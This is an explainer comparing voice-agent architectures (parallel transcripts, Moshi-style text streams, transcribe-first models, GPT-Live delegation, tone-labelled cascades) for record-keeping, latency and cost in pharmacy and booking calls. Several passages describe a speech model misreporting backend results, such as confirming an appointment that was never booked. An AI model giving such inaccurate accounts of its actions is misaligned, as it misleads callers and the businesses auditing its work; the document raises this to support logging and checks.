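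Deleting the audio and keeping the transcript reduces the personal data stored, but it also makes transcription errors permanent. Suppose the pharmacy has deleted the recording of the caller who asked for 15 mg tablets, and its transcript shows 50 mg. A hash can prove that nobody has edited the transcript since the call, and the version number can identify the recogniser that produced it, but neither can show which dose she asked for. The pharmacy should therefore set a deadline for customer disputes before it decides when to delete recordings.

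## Designs that combine direct speech with a text record

If a pharmacy has deleted its call recordings, it can check a dose mentioned on a call only if the agent also kept it as text, which depends on how the agent is built. Six designs give an agent at least some access to the sound of a call and also leave a text record. They differ in which part of the system produces the text and whether the agent's reply depends on it. These differences determine what someone can later prove from the text.

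### A transcript on the side

A parallel transcript is the easiest of these designs to add to an existing speech-to-speech agent. It adds no delay because the reply doesn't wait for it, but it shows only how a model other than the agent's transcribed the caller's speech.

A saved copy of a call's audio is useful, but it can differ from what the speech model received. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes a second connection that sends a business's server a live copy of both sides of a call. The copy of the caller's side has no timestamps and doesn't confirm that the model processed the sound. It also includes anything the caller said while the developer had muted the model's input. If a customer reads out a card's security code during the mute, the copy contains the code even though the model never received it. A server that connects late misses the start of the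 call.

### A script for the synthesiser

Some speech models take in audio but write their reply as text, which a separate synthesiser then reads aloud. Ultravox worked this way in Billa's tests. Developers can do the same with OpenAI's Realtime API because they can ask a model that has received audio for a text-only response, as OpenAI's guide to transcribing with a separate request shows. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni does both steps in one system. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, Alibaba trained a "thinker" that generates text together with a "talker" that generates speech.

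VentureBeat calls such systems "half-cascades" and applies the term to Gemini Live and the Realtime API in general. It says both reason in text before producing speech, but offers no technical evidence.

The spoken reply depends on the text, so the log contains the exact script. As in an ordinary cascade, a developer can check each sentence before it becomes speech. The design delays the reply by the time needed to write a first sentence, plus the time the synthesiser takes to start, which was 316 ms in the Salesforce tutorial.

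This design produces text only for the agent's side of the call. If the agent says "I'll refill your tablets" and requests 50 mg, the log doesn't show whether the caller asked for 50 mg. Having the agent read the dose back to the caller partly fixes this, because the agent's script then includes the dose it is using.

### Text that guides the speech

Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai introduced in 2024, generates text and sound together. The text consists of the words that Moshi is speaking, not private reasoning, although its developers call it an "inner monologue".

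*RetroThinker* (2026) describes how Moshi works in steps of 80 ms. At each step:

1. An audio codec, a program that converts sound to numbers and back, turns the latest 80 ms of the caller's speech into eight audio tokens.
2. A large network takes in the caller's audio, Moshi's own audio and Moshi's text so far, and predicts the next piece of text.
3. A second network uses the first one's output to predict eight audio tokens, which become the next 80 ms of Moshi's voice.

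A second of speech takes 12.5 steps but usually contains only three or four text tokens, according to *FLM-Audio* (2025). Moshi fills the remaining steps with padding, so each word appears in the text when it is spoken.

The text affects the speech. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) explains that a developer can make Moshi start a reply by inserting the text marker that ends a stretch of padding. But speech models can work without text. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes dGSLM, a 2022 model that learned turn-taking and even laughter from two streams of audio alone.

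Moshi's text stream adds little delay. The survey gives a latency of roughly 200 ms for the whole model, about the same as the usual gap between human speakers. The stream is a timed record of the agent's side of the call and contains nothing the caller said. The audio may also differ from this record, because the second network can mispronounce a word that is correct in the text.

The model in *FLM-Audio* writes each sentence without padding, starting at most about two tokens before the speech, and then pauses the text until the speech catches up. Its latency is the same as Moshi's, but its text is closer to the unbroken sentences that language models are trained on.

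A full-duplex model could leave time for a safety check without a buffer if its text runs far enough ahead of its voice. In the earlier example, the unsafe sentence "If the pain gets worse, you can safely double the dose tonight" lasts 4.8 seconds. At three or four tokens a second, it contains about 17 text tokens. FLM-Audio could write them all in 17 steps of 80 ms, or about 1.4 seconds. A check that takes one second would flag the sentence at 2.4 seconds, before the agent says "double" at 3.2 seconds. Moshi would write "dose" only as it says the word, at 4.0 seconds, so the same check would finish after the sentence had ended. This is a calculation from the published timing, and a real test might find other delays.

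Text that runs ahead is a worse record of what the caller heard, because an interruption leaves more unspoken words in it.

Developers continue to build on Moshi. In January 2026, Nvidia released PersonaPlex, a version of Moshi with control over the agent's voice and role. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* adds written reasoning to Moshi-style models. If a log contains both the reasoning and the spoken words, the reasoning has to be labeled. Otherwise, a reviewer may think the caller heard an idea that the model rejected.

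OpenAI provides the text of GPT-Live's replies but did not disclose the model's architecture at launch, so outsiders can't tell whether that text guides the speech, as in Moshi, or is only a record of it.

### Text before the answer

A single model can also transcribe the caller's speech and then answer with access to both the transcript and the audio. In principle, this combines a cascade's text record with a speech model's access to tone. *Listening or Reading?* (Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model still uses the audio once it has a transcript.

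One study tested a 7-billion-parameter model on speech translation, not on voice-agent tasks. The model transcribed English speech and then translated it into one of six languages. The study compared translations made with the audio still available to those made from only the model's own transcript, which turned the model into a cascade. If the audio helped, translations should have been better when the model could use it.

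One test replaced part of the transcript with fluent nonsense but left the audio unchanged. For example, "The crust is about 70 km thick" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick". As more of the transcript was replaced, the standard model mostly translated the wrong words, and its translations got worse at almost the same rate with the audio as without it.

They also estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the translation, and tested the model on pairs of sentences whose meaning changes with emphasis. The table compares three ways of training the model. The last two columns give the percentage of pairs in which the model translated both sentences appropriately, counting ties as half.

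| Training | Contribution of the audio | Emphasis score, transcript only | Emphasis score, transcript and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.3% | 15.3 | 16.6 |
| Mostly direct translation, without a transcript | 3.5% | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| A quarter of examples with corrupted transcripts | 5.1% | 15.4 | 17.7 |

Training on corrupted transcripts worked best. The resulting model translated almost as well when 30% of the transcript's words were replaced, and its ordinary translation quality was slightly higher than the standard model's. It still depended mainly on the transcript, and all the emphasis scores were poor.

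This improvement makes the transcript less useful to an auditor. If a voice agent behaves like the standard model, its transcript explains its actions well. For example, if it transcribes a dose as 50 mg, it orders 50 mg. An agent that can overrule a bad transcript is safer for the caller, but its transcript might show 50 mg beside a correct order for 15 mg. The transcript would no longer be a full account of what the agent acted on. This drawback is worth accepting because the tool log still records the order.

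The transcript also takes time to write. A 20-word request is about 25 tokens, so a model that generates 100 tokens a second would start its answer a quarter of a second later, unless it transcribes while the caller is still speaking.

### Delegation

Handing the reasoning to a text model can greatly improve an agent's answers. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live backed by a reasoning model answered 84.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Advanced Voice Mode, which did its own reasoning, answered 45.3% correctly.

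GPT-Live doesn't call tools itself, according to Pipecat's documentation, so every action it takes for a caller goes through the backend. Developers choose whether OpenAI's service runs the backend model (Responses delegation) or the business does (client delegation). The table, based on OpenAI's guide, shows what passes between the two models.

| | Responses delegation | Client delegation |
|---|---|---|
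| Caller's audio | Not sent automatically | Not sent automatically |
| Request to the backend | OpenAI's service supplies the conversation context | The business's software assembles it from the transcript and its own records |
| Log of that request | The forwarded events omit the backend's input | The business can save exactly what it sent |
| Tool calls | The business receives the name, arguments and identifier of each function it has to run | The business's own backend makes them |
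| Result | Can go straight back to GPT-Live | The business can check, edit or discard it first |

Responses delegation leaves a gap for auditors because the events the business receives don't include the input to the backend. If a caller asks for Friday and the backend looks up Thursday, the business can log the lookup and its result, but it can't tell from those events which day reached the backend. Client delegation takes more work but leaves a better record of what was sent to the backend.

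The weak point of this design is the transcript. Pipecat sends the backend everything said since the previous handoff and leaves it to work out the request. OpenAI warns in its migration guide that the notice of a new task may arrive before the transcript of the caller's sentence is complete. If the caller says "Thursday, actually, Friday instead", software that acts at once could look up the wrong day. OpenAI advises holding the notice until the request is clear, numbering each version of the request, and ignoring results for old versions. Ignoring an old result only stops the agent from announcing it, so if the software has already booked Thursday, someone still has to cancel the booking.

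The backend sends its answer to GPT-Live as text. In client delegation, this text arrives in messages of at most 500 tokens. One type of message contains information for the agent to say aloud, and another contains background it can use if needed. OpenAI trained GPT-Live to paraphrase the first type, so even a correct answer can change before the caller hears it.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the software sends GPT-Live a background note that it is checking Thursday and has not booked an appointment. The architecture doesn't prevent the agent from still telling the caller, "You're all set for Thursday." OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* also cautions that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" doesn't confirm that any backend work has started.

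The log makes such mistakes easy to trace. A reviewer can compare the tool's result, the text sent to GPT-Live and the transcript of what GPT-Live said. If the first two show no booking but the transcript shows GPT-Live confirming one, the speech model introduced the error. Where exact wording matters, OpenAI suggests that the application play a recorded clip and control the agent's audio while the clip plays.

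During a long call, the agent can lose early details that are still in the business's transcript. GPT-Live can hold 128,000 tokens of context, including audio. When a call has used more than 90% of that, the service switches to a fresh copy of the model with the original instructions and no more than 8,192 tokens of history, part of which may be a summary. A reviewer who finds the caller's allergy in the transcript therefore can't assume that the agent still had it half an hour later. OpenAI tells developers to store important facts and confirmed actions in their own application.

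Delegation doesn't slow down small talk, because GPT-Live keeps talking while the backend works. The caller still waits for the substance of the answer, and in the freight test each tool call added about a second.

### Words with tone labels

The sixth design is the labelled cascade that Pappas promotes. The language model receives the words and labels for how they sounded. For example, a request for a refill might arrive with the label "short of breath, 0.8".

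This design gives the most complete record of what the language model received. If the agent transfers the breathless caller to a pharmacist, a reviewer can see the label that prompted the transfer. No speech-to-speech model provides such a label. The reviewer still needs the recording to check whether the label was right.

The labelling model can run at the same time as the recogniser, so it need not add much delay, but the cascade still has its usual wait for the end of the turn. VentureBeat reports that Together AI gets the total delay below 500 ms by running all three stages on the same group of processors. This looks like a supplier's figure, and it is far lower than the cascades' delays in the freight test.

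When speech is transcribed before it reaches the language model, software can first remove a card number from the text. A speech-to-speech model receives the number as sound, so there is no equivalent point at which to remove it.

OpenAI's migration guide suggests detecting answering machines with a separate Realtime session that receives a copy of the call audio and reports whether a person or a machine has answered. The application checks the label, allows "unknown", and can change the verdict on later evidence, since a short "hello" may be the start of a voicemail greeting. Developers could use the same arrangement to send a text backend a label when a caller sounds short of breath. Emotion labels would need more care in the EU, where they may make the system high-risk.

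### The six designs compared

| Design | What goes in, and where text arises | Does the reply depend on the text? | What the record proves | Added delay | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel transcript | Audio; a separate recogniser transcribes a copy | No | How another model interpreted the caller | None | The transcript is wrong and nobody notices |
| Audio in, text out | Audio; the model writes its reply | Yes, on the agent's script | The script the synthesiser received | Time to write and synthesise a first sentence | A misheard word leaves no trace |
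| Text stream | Audio; the model writes its own words as it speaks | Yes, in Moshi | What the model set out to say | Very little | The text contains words that never played |
| Transcribe first | Audio; the model transcribes the caller, then answers | Mostly | What the model wrote down before answering | Time to write the transcript | The model trusts its transcript over the audio |
| Delegation | Audio for the speech model, text for the backend | Yes, for actions and researched answers | Which actions the backend requested and what came back | About a second per tool call in the freight test | The speech model misreports the result |
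| Cascade with tone labels | Text and labels made from the audio | Yes | Exactly what the language model received | The usual wait for the end of a turn | A word or label is wrong, or no label fits |

None of these records proves what the caller said. The transcribe-first model and the labelled cascade come closest to showing how the agent interpreted the caller, because each transcribes the caller's words and then relies on the transcript. Delegation gives the best evidence of what the agent did.

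A system can also combine these designs. GPT-Live pairs delegation with transcripts of both speakers, and a business can add a separate speech recogniser to any of the six designs.

### What a parallel transcript costs

OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page lists a price of $0.05 a minute for a GPT-Live session, excluding the backend model, and no separate charge for the built-in transcripts. A business can also pay for a second, independent transcript, made during the call or afterwards. Live transcription costs $0.017 a minute, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe* page. For finished recordings, OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* page lists a price of $0.0045.

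| | Per minute | Five-minute call | 10,000 such calls | Increase over voice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live session | $0.05 | $0.25 | $2,500 | – |
| Live transcript | $0.017 | $0.085 | $850 | 34% |
| Transcript after the call | $0.0045 | $0.0225 | $225 | 9% |

Transcription adds a smaller percentage to the cost when backend work is included. OpenAI's *GPT-Live usage and costs* gives the example of a 90-second conversation that costs $0.075 for voice and $0.02 for backend work. Transcribing it live would add 27% to the $0.095 total, and transcribing it later would add 7%.

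These figures assume that the business transcribes one audio stream per call. Transcribing the caller's and the agent's channels as separate files doubles the cost, but this is rarely necessary because the business already has the agent's text.

A live second transcript is worth paying for only if something has to act on it during the call. For records, the cheaper, non-live version is enough, and it is most useful as a check on the built-in transcript. If one transcript has 15 mg and the other has 50 mg, software can send that passage to a person. This check will miss errors that both recognisers make.

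Staff time costs far more than either recogniser. At $20 an hour, listening to one five-minute call costs $1.67, about 74 times as much as transcribing it afterwards. If a reviewer can use the second transcript to find which ten seconds to play, the staff time saved is worth much more than the transcript costs.

### Three kinds of call

In casual conversation, such as practising Spanish or talking about a bad day, people want quick, natural replies, and the agent usually takes no action. A full-duplex model suits this best, and the text it produces itself can be used for captions and chat history. A wrong word in the history is annoying but seldom harmful, so a separate speech recogniser isn't worth the money or the extra copy of a private conversation.

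The text may still be useful for safety. For most applications, OpenAI recommends monitoring the transcripts of both speakers while the conversation continues instead of holding back the audio. The service can delete this text soon afterwards unless the user wants to keep it or a safety check flags something.

Delegation works well for appointment booking because the booking system records the important facts and the caller can correct a mistake before the appointment is booked. Suppose a caller asks for Tuesday but the transcript has Thursday. The backend, working from the transcript, finds a slot on Thursday at 2 p.m., and the agent offers it. The caller objects, the software records Tuesday as a new version of the request, and the backend searches again.

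As a safeguard, OpenAI's sample instructions require the caller to confirm the exact slot before it is booked, and tell the backend to discard that confirmation if the date, time zone or slot changes. The application should enforce the same rule in code, since a model can fail to follow instructions. If the connection drops during the booking, the software should check the calendar before trying again, to avoid booking the caller twice.

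For this kind of call, the business should keep the tool log, the text it sent to GPT-Live and the transcript of the agent's confirmation. Client delegation also lets the business keep the exact request. A recording is useful until the appointment has taken place, because a caller who expected a different day will complain then.

On a regulated payment or medical call, where a wrong sentence could cause harm or break a rule, the business needs to check the agent's words before the caller hears them. A cascade makes this simple, and so does a model that takes in audio and replies in text. The extra wait is acceptable on a call about a prescription or a bank transfer.

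Developers can also check GPT-Live's speech before the caller hears it, but this takes more work. According to OpenAI's guide to server-side controls, the developer has to hold the audio, divide it into segments, match each segment to its transcript, and release it only after a check. GPT-Live doesn't provide a tool for dividing the audio. Blocked segments also stay in the model's context, so the agent may continue as if the caller had heard them.

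Card details should still go through the keypad, because muting GPT-Live's input would leave them in the copy sent to the server.

On a medical call, it is safest if the dose never depends on speech recognition. For a refill, the pharmacy's software can look up the caller's prescription, and the agent can ask whether she wants "the fifteen milligram tablets, one five". Once she agrees, the software should copy the dose from the prescription record into the refill request. If she asks for a dose that isn't on her record, the agent should transfer her to a pharmacist. The pharmacy should keep the recording until its deadline for disputes has passed, so that someone can check what she agreed to.
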